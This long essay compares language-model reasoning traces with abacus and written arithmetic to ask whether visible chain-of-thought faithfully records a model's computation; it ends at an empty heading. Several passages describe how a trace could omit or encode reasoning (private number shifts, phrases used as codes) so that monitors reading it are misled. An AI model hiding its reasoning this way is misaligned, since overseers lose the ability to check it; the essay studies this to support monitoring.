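# The abacus and the reasoning trace: can visible working be a faithful record of a language model's computation?

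## What a reasoning trace is and what a faithful record would be

An abacus is a frame of sliding beads whose positions represent a number. An onlooker who knows the rules can check a calculation move by move, because the beads show the number the operator is working on. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also show their working by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Researchers disagree about whether a reader can check a model's answer from the trace in the same way. The steps may record the calculation that produced the answer, or they may be a plausible derivation that differs from the calculation inside the model, which the trace doesn't show.

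### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. How a number is split into tokens depends on the model. The Qwen2.5 models in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) split numbers digit by digit, so 204 is three tokens. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the subject of *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. A sum that a reader sees as three columns of digits may therefore reach the network as one token for each number, with a plus sign between them.

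To produce text, the network runs over everything written so far and yields one next token. Such a run is a forward pass. The tokens, turned into long lists of numbers, go up through a fixed stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B), and each layer transforms what it receives from the one below. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. At the top of the stack the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability; the program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

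$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ new tokens, $M$ is one forward pass including the choice of token, and $\oplus$ means "append". A trace of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and each pass can do only as much work as the layers allow.

A calculation can thus happen in the model's layers or in the text it writes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests a model on addition problems with two different instructions, either to give only the answer or to solve the problem step by step. The model has to do all the arithmetic in its layers when it gives only the answer, but it writes out some of the results when it works step by step. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call work that stays in the internal activity implicit reasoning and work written out in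 tokens explicit reasoning. The layers keep computing while the model writes out its steps, so halfway through a derivation it may already have the final answer in its internal activity, where a reader of the text can't see it.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Written steps were first used to get around the fixed amount of computation in a single pass. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues pointed out in *Show Your Work* (2021) that a model asked for a result in one pass cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. They trained models on sums that included the schoolbook working, which they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 and 7 being added, 6 written down with "C: 1" for the carry, then 2, 5 and the carried 1 added to get 8, and finally the answer, 86. They put spaces between the digits so that each would be its own token. The working was meant to help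 the model compute the answer, though the researchers also found it useful for spotting common errors.

Within two months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar working without extra training. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight worked examples before the question, each with a few short steps in prose, and sufficiently large models followed the pattern. Both sides of the later dispute already appear in their paper. They call the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but add in brackets that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remains an open question.

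With reasoning models, the written steps became a product of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long trace before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The company showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw traces, partly because it might later want to monitor the traces, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It qualified this hope with the phrase "Assuming it is faithful and legible".

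*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its own reasoning models, shows how little such training can require of a trace. The reward for R1-Zero depended on a correct final answer and on placing the reasoning between the required markers, but did not assess the reasoning itself. The traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and for the follow-up model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. Training on final answers favours traces that lead to right answers, whether or not they also inform a reader.

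### Faithful and plausible

The terms used to discuss this problem are older than reasoning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have one quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote could produce a persuasive explanation for a decision it had no part in making. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the program's actual grounds.

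Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Ratings by human readers therefore measure plausibility, however carefully the readers work. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation approximates the computation and loses some of it, so a determined search for counterexamples will nearly always succeed. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input.

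They left open what "accurately reflects" means, and Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, still find no consensus on what counts as faithful reasoning. This is partly because "a faithful record" conflates at least five properties: step validity, causal dependence, sufficiency, shared meaning and completeness.

### Five properties in one short sum

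Suppose a model has to add 204 and 443, and writes:

> 204 + 400 = 604
> 604 + 40 = 644
> 644 + 3 = 647

*Step validity* means that each line follows correctly from the ones before it. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the model. These lines pass, and would pass equally if a teacher had written them. Writing steps down does not make them valid, because a scratchpad preserves intermediate results but does not check the steps between them, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes. Suppose the model had instead written 604 + 40 = 634 and then 637. If that mistake is how it reached 637, the trace is an accurate record of a bad calculation. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not make sound reasoning a strict requirement of faithfulness. The term is not always used this way.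 In *FACT-E* (2026), "intra-chain faithfulness" refers to the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is close to step validity.

*Causal dependence* means that the answer depends on the written steps, so changing a step changes what follows. An experimenter can test this by stopping the model after the first line, changing 604 to 704 and letting it continue. This works because, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains, a restarted model cannot distinguish an edited trace from its own. If the model then answers 747, the later lines relied on the altered one. If it answers 647, it reached that number some other way, perhaps directly from the question, which is still in the text.

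Wang and colleagues turn these two outcomes into definitions. Let $e_1$ be the question, 204 + 443, and $e_2$ the expression that remains after the first step, 604 + 43. In perfect stepwise reasoning the solution is a function of $e_2$ alone, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it is a function of $e_1$ alone. If $e_2$ is changed to 704 + 43, stepwise reasoning gives 747 and skip-step reasoning still gives 647. If $e_2$ is left unchanged, both give 647, so a reader cannot tell by checking the arithmetic which kind of reasoning produced the answer.

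A step can also depend on the wrong things. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares what a step depends on with what its meaning implies it should depend on, and counts any extra dependence as unfaithfulness. The last line of the sum should depend only on 644 and on the 3 from the question. If changing the 604 in the first line changed the answer while 644 stayed the same, the answer would depend on the trace through some path other than the written arithmetic.

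*Sufficiency* means that the visible working contains everything needed to continue the calculation, given the rules for continuing it. If the question is covered and the trace stops at "644", a newcomer can't continue, because nothing shows that 3 remains to be added. "644, 3 still to add" would be sufficient. A sufficient trace may still record very little of how the calculation reached that point. The 644 could have come from 204 + 440 or from 600 + 44, and the remaining work would be the same.

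*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses "sufficient" in a second sense. A trace $C$ is sufficient in this sense when it leaves little uncertainty about the answer $A$, meaning that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. The single line "the answer is 647" is therefore sufficient, even though it shows no working.

*Shared meaning* requires the system to use the symbols with the meanings a reader gives them. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds ten to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. For this sum, the page would show 614, then 654, then an answer of 647. A reader would see two wrong totals followed by the right answer. Yet each total feeds the next, an edit to 614 would change the result, and the text is enough to continue the sum, given the program's private rules. So causal dependence and sufficiency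 can both hold while shared meaning fails. Levy and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in prose, where a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something else. They argue only that this is possible, and they allow that training on human language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses.

Shared meaning is also different from being easy to read, since the shifted totals are legible but misleading. The grading instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) score legibility, whether a person can follow the text, separately from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A trace in a language other than the question's can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

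*Completeness* means that the working includes everything that materially shaped the answer. Suppose the question includes a remark that a colleague got 647, and the model settles on that number before writing its three lines. Every line is valid, but the working leaves out the remark, which was the real source of the answer. Barez and colleagues require a trace to disclose the factors that were causally critical, but not to match the internal computation operation by operation.

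Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the usual label for this kind of omission is too harsh. Putting a computation spread across a whole network into a line of prose must leave something out, and a hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the trace. Suppose the colleague's figure was 657, and the model writes 604 + 40 = 654 and then 654 + 3 = 657. The colleague's remark caused the error in 604 + 40, and the answer follows from that error. Under Jia and colleagues' definition, this trace is complete, because once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer ($I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $P$ is the prompt, $A$ the answer and $C$ the trace). By the standard of Barez and colleagues, it is incomplete, because it omits the decisive factor. A reader can find the mistake in the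 trace but can't learn from it why the model made that mistake. A record of how an answer came about should show both, so the stricter standard is better here.

### Looking inside the model

Editing a trace tests causal dependence from the outside. Finding out whether a model had its answer early, or used its symbols in the ordinary way, usually takes some access to its internal activity. Two common tools are probes and patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a value, such as an intermediate sum, from that activity. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained separate probes on every layer of one model to read quantities such as a column's sum and incoming carry. Patching replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run to see what changes.

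*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses probing and patching on word problems of the form a + b − c. In one, a girl has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, and the model writes only how many are left. A probe looks for the last digit of the unwritten 60. Patching then swaps activity between two such problems to test whether the digit the model writes changes. Patching is necessary because a probe can find a value that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, the model could reach 47 some other way and then add 13 back to get 60. A probe that finds 60 can't distinguish this from a model that computed 47 from 60.

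## How an abacus computes and what an onlooker can check

The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has five beads in each column, one above a horizontal bar and four below it. *A Feel for Numbers* (Cho and So, 2018) describes how children in abacus schools learn to move the beads. They push the top bead down to the bar with the index finger to add five to the column, and push a lower bead up to the bar with the thumb to add one. Beads away from the bar count as zero. The columns stand for ones, tens, hundreds and so on from right to left, as in a written number.

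Each column of a soroban has one five-bead and four one-beads, which allow 2 × 5 = 10 arrangements, one for each digit from 0 to 9. An onlooker who knows how the beads represent digits and which column holds the ones can read only one number from any arrangement. The traditional Chinese abacus has two five-beads and five one-beads in each column, so some numbers can be shown in more than one way. For example, a column can hold ten as two fives or as one five and five ones.

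### Adding 38 to 47

The operator first sets 47 on the frame by moving four one-beads to the bar in the tens column, and the five-bead and two one-beads in the ones column. The operator then adds the three tens of 38. All four one-beads in the tens column are already at the bar, so the operator uses 3 = 5 − 2, bringing the five-bead down and moving two one-beads back. The frame now shows 77.

The operator still has to add 8. The ones column holds 7 and has no room for 8 more, so the operator adds 10 and takes away 2 instead. Adding a one-bead in the tens column makes 87, and taking away two one-beads in the ones column makes 85, which is the answer.

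| Frame shows | Tens column | Ones column | Change | Still to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | four ones | a five and two ones | | 38 |
| 77 | a five and two ones | a five and two ones | +30 | 8 |
| 87 | a five and three ones | a five and two ones | +10 | −2 |
| 85 | a five and three ones | a five | −2 | 0 |

Abacus schools teach these substitutions as rules for "complements" of 5 and 10, each with its own finger movements. Cho and So compare the training to the way a pianist learns hand positions. An operator solves a longer problem by combining the same few movements in sequence.

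An onlooker can read the number at every state and work out how much it changed each time. The three changes add up to 38, so the operator has added the right amount. The onlooker can also see the order of the changes. An operator who removes the two ones before carrying the ten goes from 77 to 75 and then to 85, so the frame never shows 87.

Watching also helps to locate a mistake. Suppose the operator removes two one-beads from the tens column but forgets to bring down the five-bead. The column drops from 4 to 2 and the frame shows 27, although the operator is supposed to be adding. If nobody notices, the final answer is 35.

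The onlooker needs to know the method, because some of the states are only halfway through a step. The frame shows 87, two more than the final answer, when the operator has added ten in place of eight but has not yet taken two away. It may also have shown 97 just before 77, if the operator lowered the five-bead before moving the two one-beads back. An onlooker who took every number on the frame for a finished partial sum would think that the operator had overshot twice.

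### What the operator has to know

The beads don't show why the operator chose a move. At 47, all four one-beads in the tens column are already raised, so the operator can't push up three more, but has to remember that adding five and taking away two gives the same result.

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, offer a way to describe this division of labour. They study tasks that draw on information both in a person's mind and in the surroundings. Internal representations are those in the mind, such as memorised rules and mental images. External representations are those in the world, including physical symbols, such as written digits and abacus beads, and rules that an object's shape enforces. Zhang and Norman argue that psychologists must separate the two to explain how people do these tasks. Otherwise they may credit the mind with complexity that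 belongs to the object.

Zhang and Norman's main example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move three disks between three poles, one disk at a time. In their version, a disk may move only to a pole where it will be the largest, and only the largest disk on a pole may move. Players have to memorise the first rule but not the second, because the largest disk is always on top and has to come off first. In another version, with cups of coffee in place of disks, a player who broke the first rule would spill the coffee, so players don't have to memorise that rule either.

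A soroban enforces a few rules in this way. A column can't show more than nine, and a bead can't slide from the tens to the ones. But the frame doesn't prevent mistakes in addition. It didn't stop the operator from forgetting the five-bead, because 27 and 77 are both valid arrangements of beads. An onlooker therefore has to know the rules of addition to check the work, just as the operator had to know them to do it.

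People also hold part of a written number's meaning in memory. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) gives the example of 447, where the middle 4 stands for forty because its shape means four and its place multiplies that by ten. People can see a digit's position but have to memorise its value, as Zhang and Wang note in *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks*. A newcomer could not work out from the shape "4" that it means four.

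Zhang and Norman put the soroban in a different class from written digits. Its beads show the value of a digit through their number and their position relative to the bar, and the column gives the power of ten. If $a_i$ is the number of five-beads at the bar in column $i$ (0 or 1) and $b_i$ the number of one-beads (0 to 4), counting columns from zero at the right, the frame shows

$$N = \sum_i (5a_i + b_i)\,10^i$$

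An abacus shows 85 as (5 + 3) × 10 + (5 + 0) × 1. A newcomer could count the beads without knowing any numerals, but would still have to learn that the top bead is worth five.

Even a very explicit display leaves part of the calculation in memory. Zhang and Norman break the multiplication of two digits into five steps. To multiply 40 by 30, a person reads the places of the digits, adds those places together, reads the values 4 and 3, multiplies them to get 12, and attaches the right power of ten. With written numerals, the three steps that concern place can use information on the page. If the display also shows the values, as beads do by quantity, the person can read those from it too. But people usually multiply 4 by 3 in their heads, since most have memorised the multiplication table. An onlooker would see the 4, the 3 and the 12, but would have to infer the multiplication.

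Putting information in view can also change how people do a task. Zhang and Wang asked 32 students which of two numbers on a screen was larger. One of the two was always 55 or 65. In earlier experiments, people had held the comparison number in memory and seemed to treat each two-digit number as a single quantity, answering faster the further apart the numbers were. Zhang and Wang's students were slower to compare 65 with 36–39 than with 41–44, although 36–39 are further from 65, apparently because the final digits 6–9 are larger than the 5 in 65. Zhang and Wang conclude that people compare numbers differently when both are visible. They also made other changes, including to the question and the number of comparison values, so the display may not account for all of the difference.

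An operator can also know the moves without knowing why they work. Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, distinguish routine experts, who are fast and accurate at a fixed procedure, from adaptive experts, who understand it well enough to change it. They report that abacus lessons made third-graders quicker and more accurate at addition and subtraction on paper, but did not improve their understanding of carrying and borrowing. An onlooker who watches a child move the beads from 47 to 85 can't tell from the moves whether the child knows why taking away two helps to add eight.

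### Taking part in a calculation and recording it

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further than Zhang and Norman, arguing that objects outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. They said that something in the world is part of the thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses his notebook to look up a museum's address that another visitor would remember. On their view, the notebook is part of Otto's memory. By the same reasoning, the beads are part of the operator's calculation, because they hold the 77 that the next move starts from. Others accept only the weaker claim that such objects help a mind to think.

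Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the beads can take part in the calculation without being a record of it. To take part, they need to hold the right number when the operator uses it, whereas a record has to let someone find out later what happened. Once the frame shows 85, the beads no longer show the 77 that came before. A film of the frame would record every move, though it would contribute nothing to the answer.

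Each move on an abacus erases the previous state. Someone who walks in when the frame shows 85 can't tell whether the operator added 38 to 47, added 15 to 70, or subtracted 5 from 90. Addition of two whole numbers can produce 85 in 86 ways, from 0 + 85 to 85 + 0.

Ehrenfeucht and Baggett (2019), in *John Leslie's (1817) view of arithmetic and its relevance for modern pedagogy*, make a similar point about counting boards, flat surfaces with loose counters that people used for the same purpose. They think it is misleading to treat these boards as early calculators. In their account, a board was more like a blackboard, or paper written on in pencil. It served as an external memory where people could record, change and erase partial results, which they could forget once they had the answer.

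Arithmetic in ink leaves a fuller record than an abacus does. A person who multiplies 47 by 38 on paper writes 376 for 47 × 8 and 1,410 for 47 × 30, then adds them to get 1,786. All three numbers stay on the page, and a teacher who finds a wrong total the next day can see which line caused it. The page still omits whatever the writer did from memory, such as recalling that 7 × 8 is 56. A reasoning trace resembles the inked page in that its earlier tokens stay in the text.

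As written arithmetic with Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits in use today, spread through Europe, "abacists" and "algorists" quarreled for a long time. *Abacists Versus Algorists* (Stone, 1972) describes this as a dispute over which numerals to use in account books, not over the abacus's lack of a log. The abacists defended Roman numerals, and the algorists wanted to replace them with the new digits. The abacists' chief objection was fraud, since a forger could change an amount by adding, removing or altering a single figure. They also feared that the ease of the new system would make accountants careless.

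In 1399 Florence forbade bankers to keep their books in the new numerals and required Roman numerals or words. Many bookkeepers later calculated with the new numerals but wrote the entries in Roman ones, so that nobody could easily change them. Stone adds that people had raised the same objections centuries before, when Roman numerals began to replace numbers written as words.

These disputes were over the amounts that people wrote down to keep, however they had calculated them. But they do point to a problem with any lasting record: someone can alter it later. Anyone who checks a page of working has to trust that it hasn't been changed since it was written. Watching someone use an abacus avoids this problem, but the onlooker has to be there during the calculation.

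### When the beads are gone

Hatano and Inagaki report that abacus experts calculate as accurately without the instrument as with it, and often faster. They imagine an abacus and move its beads in their minds. An expert could work out 47 + 38 this way and then set the beads of a real abacus directly to 85. An onlooker would see the tens column change from 4 to 8 and the ones column from 7 to 5, but would learn nothing about how the expert got the answer.

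Psychologists had no beads to watch when these experts calculated mentally, so they looked for indirect signs of what the experts were doing. One sign is that operators often move their hands as if they were using a real abacus. Cho and So studied this in 57 beginners, 65 intermediate learners and 54 advanced learners, all aged six to eight, at an abacus school in Singapore. They randomly assigned each child to use a real abacus, calculate mentally with their hands free, or calculate mentally while unable to move their hands.

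Beginners did well with the real abacus and badly without it, and their gestures in the air were inaccurate. Intermediate learners gestured accurately and did worse when they couldn't move their hands, so the movements seem to have helped them calculate. An observer who knew the finger rules might have followed part of the sum by watching their hands. Advanced learners also gestured accurately but scored just as well with their hands restrained, so a child who made no gestures could still have been using a mental abacus.

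Hatano, Miyake and Binks (1977) had earlier found a similar pattern in ten skilled abacus users. As Cho and So summarise it, most did worse when the researchers stopped them from moving their hands or had them tap their fingers, but the two most advanced still answered nearly all the problems correctly. Such interference occupies something the calculation may need, so if performance falls, the calculation probably relied on it. People whose performance holds up may never have relied on it or may have found another way, and with only two people in the top group it is hard to say more. Later results don't settle the matter, since Cho and So also cite a study in which advanced learners did far worse when the researchers interfered with their movements.

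Hatano and Inagaki describe "grand experts" who could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, but had an ordinary span of about seven items for letters of the alphabet or names of fruit. Their memory for digits also suffered when they had to deal with visual or spatial material at the same time. This pattern makes more sense if the experts were storing the digits as beads on an imagined frame, which can't represent letters or fruit, than if they had better memories in general.

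In *Mental Abacus*, James Stigler (1984) found that when abacus-trained children in Taiwan calculated mentally, their wrong answers were often out by five in one column. This fits the design of the frame, on which a single misplaced bead can make a difference of five. For example, someone who adds 47 and 38 in the usual written way and forgets to carry gets 75. Losing track of the five-bead in the tens column of an imagined soroban gives 35 instead, so that error points to an abacus.

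Stigler also showed the children pictures of abacus states and asked whether they had come up during a sum. The children could tell which states belonged to the calculation. For 47 + 38, that would mean recognising 77 and rejecting, say, 67. This fits the idea that they had gone through those states in their minds, but it is weaker evidence than the errors, because a child who knows the rules could work out afterwards which states the sum should include. Mistakes of five are much harder to explain if the child used some other method.

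Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, ran three experiments with children in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out how anyone could hold so many beads in mind. Visual memory can usually keep track of only three or four things at once, while an abacus showing a four-digit number has 20 beads in those columns alone. The children ran into difficulty when numbers grew beyond about three or four columns. Frank and Barner proposed that the children store each column as one unit that includes the details of its beads. In a separate test, which Cho and So summarise, abacus experts estimated the number of dots on a card about as well as untrained people did. The experts' advantage therefore seems to come more from how they divide up the frame than from sharper vision.

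Frank and Barner also had people calculate while doing a verbal task. The task disrupted people with no abacus training much more than it disrupted children trained on the abacus. If these children had been saying the numbers to themselves, the verbal task should have interfered more with their calculations. The small effect suggests that their working was mostly visual.

The mistakes of five, the limit on columns and the resistance to verbal distraction are together good evidence that these people calculate on an imagined abacus. This evidence comes from many sums and many people, and it concerns the kind of method they use. It can't show whether a particular child went through 77 on the way to 85, which anyone in the room could have seen if the child had used real beads.

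### The abacus and the five properties

How good a record the beads make depends on which of the five properties is at issue, and on the operator.

A strength of the abacus is that the operator and the onlooker have learned the same code. On a soroban, each digit has one bead pattern. The operator chooses which column holds the ones, so the onlooker only needs to be told that to know whether the beads mean 85, 850 or 8.5.

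How much the answer causally depends on the beads varies from person to person. Suppose an operator is adding 8 to 77, and someone secretly pushes up one more bead in the ones column, so that the frame shows 78. An operator who is working from the beads will carry ten, take away two and finish with 86. An operator who has already done the sum mentally may notice that something is wrong, or may just set the frame to 85. Cho and So's beginners, who calculated well with a real abacus and poorly without one, were evidently relying on the beads. Their advanced learners could manage without an abacus, but this doesn't show whether they ignored the beads when they had them.

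Sufficiency fails unless the operator keeps the rest of the problem somewhere visible. If the question is out of sight, a newcomer can no more continue from a frame at 77 than from the written sum that stopped at 644. Continuing from 87 is harder still, because the next move is to take two away, and only someone who knows that the operator is halfway through adding eight would think of it. An operator could solve this by setting 38 on spare columns at the left and clearing each digit after adding it, or by leaving written directions, like the "note of instructions" that Alan Turing imagined for a clerk who stops after every step.

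An onlooker can easily check step validity, but only by watching the calculation from start to finish. Valid steps don't prove that the operator used them to find the answer, because an operator who already knows it can still make every move correctly, perhaps to teach a pupil.

That is also why the abacus can't guarantee a complete record. The beads can't show the memorised rules, the operator's reasons or anything that happened before the first move, such as a hint from a colleague.

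## Whether the written text holds the whole state of the calculation

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) wanted to define what such a person could work out by following fixed rules on a paper tape, so he had to say what determines the next step. One answer is the symbols on the tape and the person's state of mind, but Turing wanted something more physical than a state of mind. He noted that a computer can always stop, forget the work and come back to it later if he leaves a note on how to continue. Turing then imagined someone who never does more than one step at a sitting, so that each note must enable this person to carry out one step and write the next note.

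The note and the tape together fix how far the work has got. Turing joined them into one string, with the symbols first, then a separator, then the note. He called this the "state formula", and each one determines the next. For the abacus sum 47 + 38, the last three might read:

> 77 | add 8
> 87 | take away 2
> 85 | stop

A newcomer who takes over at 87 can finish the sum by reading the note, which would be hard to do from the frame alone. But a written state like this is enough only for someone who also knows the general rules, since the note doesn't include instructions for taking two away. Turing put such rules in a separate axiom that relates each state formula to the one before.

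### The whiteboard

A language model writing a trace is in much the same position as Turing's forgetful computer. Levy and colleagues describe a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they first entered the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, continuing until the solution is written there.

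The obvious strategy is to write down partial results. But the person might do several calculations mentally in one interval and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that no one else understands, so an outsider could easily misread the board.

In the rule $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, the board corresponds to $S_k$, ten seconds of work to one forward pass, and the added word to the new token. The knowledge the person keeps after each reset corresponds to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that stay the same from pass to pass. The model has no separate note of instructions, so it has to work out what to do next from the board. If the board shows 204 + 443 and the trace has reached 644, the model can work out that it still has to add 3, because the question is still on the board.

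Levy and colleagues think the word "scratchpad" hides a difference between people and models. A person uses a scratchpad to supplement memory. For example, an abacus operator who has reached 77 remembers that 8 is still to come. A language model has no such memory between passes, so the text has to hold the whole state of the calculation.

### Stored keys and values

In practice, the programs that run language models keep more than the text. In each layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token, which are lists of numbers it uses when processing later tokens. The program stores these in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that the network doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text on every pass.

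Deleting the cache would lose no information, though rebuilding it would take time. A token's keys and values depend only on the weights, that token and the tokens before it. If someone clears the cache when the trace has reached 644 and gives the network the same tokens again, it computes the same keys and values, and the same probabilities for the next token.

However, the model can use intermediate results that are stored in the cache but never written down. Suppose that while writing 604, the network also computes, in a middle layer, that the answer will end in 7. The keys and values at that position may encode the 7, and later tokens can draw on it even though no 7 has appeared in the trace. The text is still sufficient, because the 7 follows from the text and the weights.

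Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, warns that later passes read the sequence of tokens, not the characters on the screen, and that different token sequences can produce the same characters. If a model's vocabulary allows 204 to be either one token or three, copying the visible number back in may not restore the sequence the model had. Models can also use only a limited length of text. When a trace exceeds that limit, the model can no longer use the oldest tokens, which may include the question.

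### The random choice of tokens

Programs often pick the next token at random, according to the network's probabilities. Suppose that after "604 + 40 =" the network gives 644 a probability of 0.97 and 634 a probability of 0.01. Two runs from the same text will usually agree, but occasionally one will pick a wrong token. The text and the weights therefore don't fully determine the next token.

Levy and colleagues deal with this by counting the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, as part of the input to $M$. In Boman's account, random bits similarly enter when the program selects a token. A program that always takes the most probable token needs no random bits.

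The seed affects only which tokens the program draws. Once the program has drawn 644, the number is in the text, and the next pass will be the same whether 644 was nearly certain or unlikely. Future draws are still open, but the text and weights fix their probabilities. A newcomer without the seed may write a different continuation from the original run, but will draw it from the same distribution. Exact repetition can also fail because of how hardware rounds and adds numbers. Boman leaves this out of the model because it matters only for bit-level reproduction.

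The text therefore holds the whole state of the calculation for a reader who has the exact tokens, the model's weights and the settings for choosing tokens. In practice this reader is another computer. A person who has only the text can probably finish the sum too, but they would use their own knowledge of arithmetic, and the model might have finished it differently. People who see only a summary of a trace, as o1's users did, don't have the state at all.

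### What a sufficient text can leave out

Levy and colleagues use a much simpler program to show how little sufficiency guarantees. It computes the Catalan numbers, which answer many counting questions. There are five ways to arrange three pairs of matching brackets, for example, and five is a Catalan number. Each one comes from all those before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

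To find the sixth number, the program runs six times and adds one number to the text each time, giving 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. On the last run it reads the first five and computes

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42$$

Given the formula, the text holds everything this run needs, but none of the five products appears in it. Levy and colleagues observe that nobody would call 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of how the program got 42, and they ask why a language model's intermediate steps should be any different.

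A reader can't even tell from the list which formula the program used. Each Catalan number also follows from the previous one alone:

$$C_n = \frac{2(2n-1)}{n+1}\,C_{n-1}$$

A program with this rule would write the same six numbers, but would get 42 by multiplying 14 by 3. To tell the two programs apart, someone could change the 5 to a 6 just before the last run. The program that uses the sum would then give 44, while the other would still give 42.

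Levy and colleagues also imagine a version that computes two numbers on each run and writes only the second, so its text would read 1, 5, 42. (They list the intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, which appears to be a slip.) Before the last run, the text contains only the question, 1 and 5. On that run, the program recomputes the numbers it skipped, works out 14 and uses it to get 42, but writes only 42. Every number in the text is correct and the text is sufficient throughout, but a reader who took it for a complete record would not know that the program had computed 14.

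A program that could do all the work in one pass would need no intermediate numbers, because the question and the formula determine the answer. A text that contains the question is therefore sufficient in this sense, even if everything after it is padding. Written steps are needed only when the work is too much for one pass, and complexity theorists have proved results about when that happens.

As in the sum with the shifted totals, the program and its reader may take the written numbers to mean different things. If the program adds ten to each number it writes, it will write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42. A reader who applied the ordinary formula to the first five numbers as written would get 1,002. More generally, text can contain information that its readers do not see.

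Levy and colleagues distinguish a log, which records what has happened, from a state, which needs only what the next step requires. They are right about the work inside each pass, which the trace leaves out, but a trace keeps more of its past than most states do. Because the model only adds to the text, anyone can cut it off after an earlier token and recover the state at that point. The trace is in effect a log of its own states, without the computation between them. A reader with the weights could recover that computation by rerunning the model, but would then have to interpret an enormous quantity of numbers for each token.

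Levy and colleagues see a tension between using the tokens as the model's state and using them as a readable explanation, because the text is the only medium for both. The tokens that help the model most might be redundant or unreadable, and orderly prose might leave out something the model needs. Training on final answers doesn't resolve this tension in favour of readability, because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* explains, it treats the trace much like internal activity. The Catalan programs prove that a text can omit or disguise something and still be sufficient, but neither they nor these arguments establish how often real traces do so.

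### The abacus and the trace side by side

| | Abacus | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a step | A few beads move, usually in one column | A full forward pass yields one token |
| Who knows the rule | The operator, and any onlooker who has learned it | The rule is in the model's weights, and nobody can yet read it off in full |
| Earlier states | Each move erases the one before | Each token adds to the text, and earlier tokens stay |
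| Meaning of the symbols | A convention fixes it for operator and onlooker alike | The model learns it in training, and it may differ from the reader's |
| Original question | Gone from the frame unless the operator sets it on spare columns | Stays in the text, so the model can recompute from it |

An onlooker can follow a calculation more easily when each step is small. When an abacus goes from 77 to 87, one bead moves, and anyone who knows the abacus can infer what the operator did. A forward pass in Llama-3-8B involves billions of multiplications, but the only visible result may be the token 647.

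Keeping the question in view lets the text hold the whole state of the calculation, which the abacus frame alone does not. But it also makes skip-step reasoning possible, because the model can work from the question instead of its written steps. An operator who has forgotten the original 47 and 38 has to continue from the 77 on the frame.

### Passing vectors instead of words

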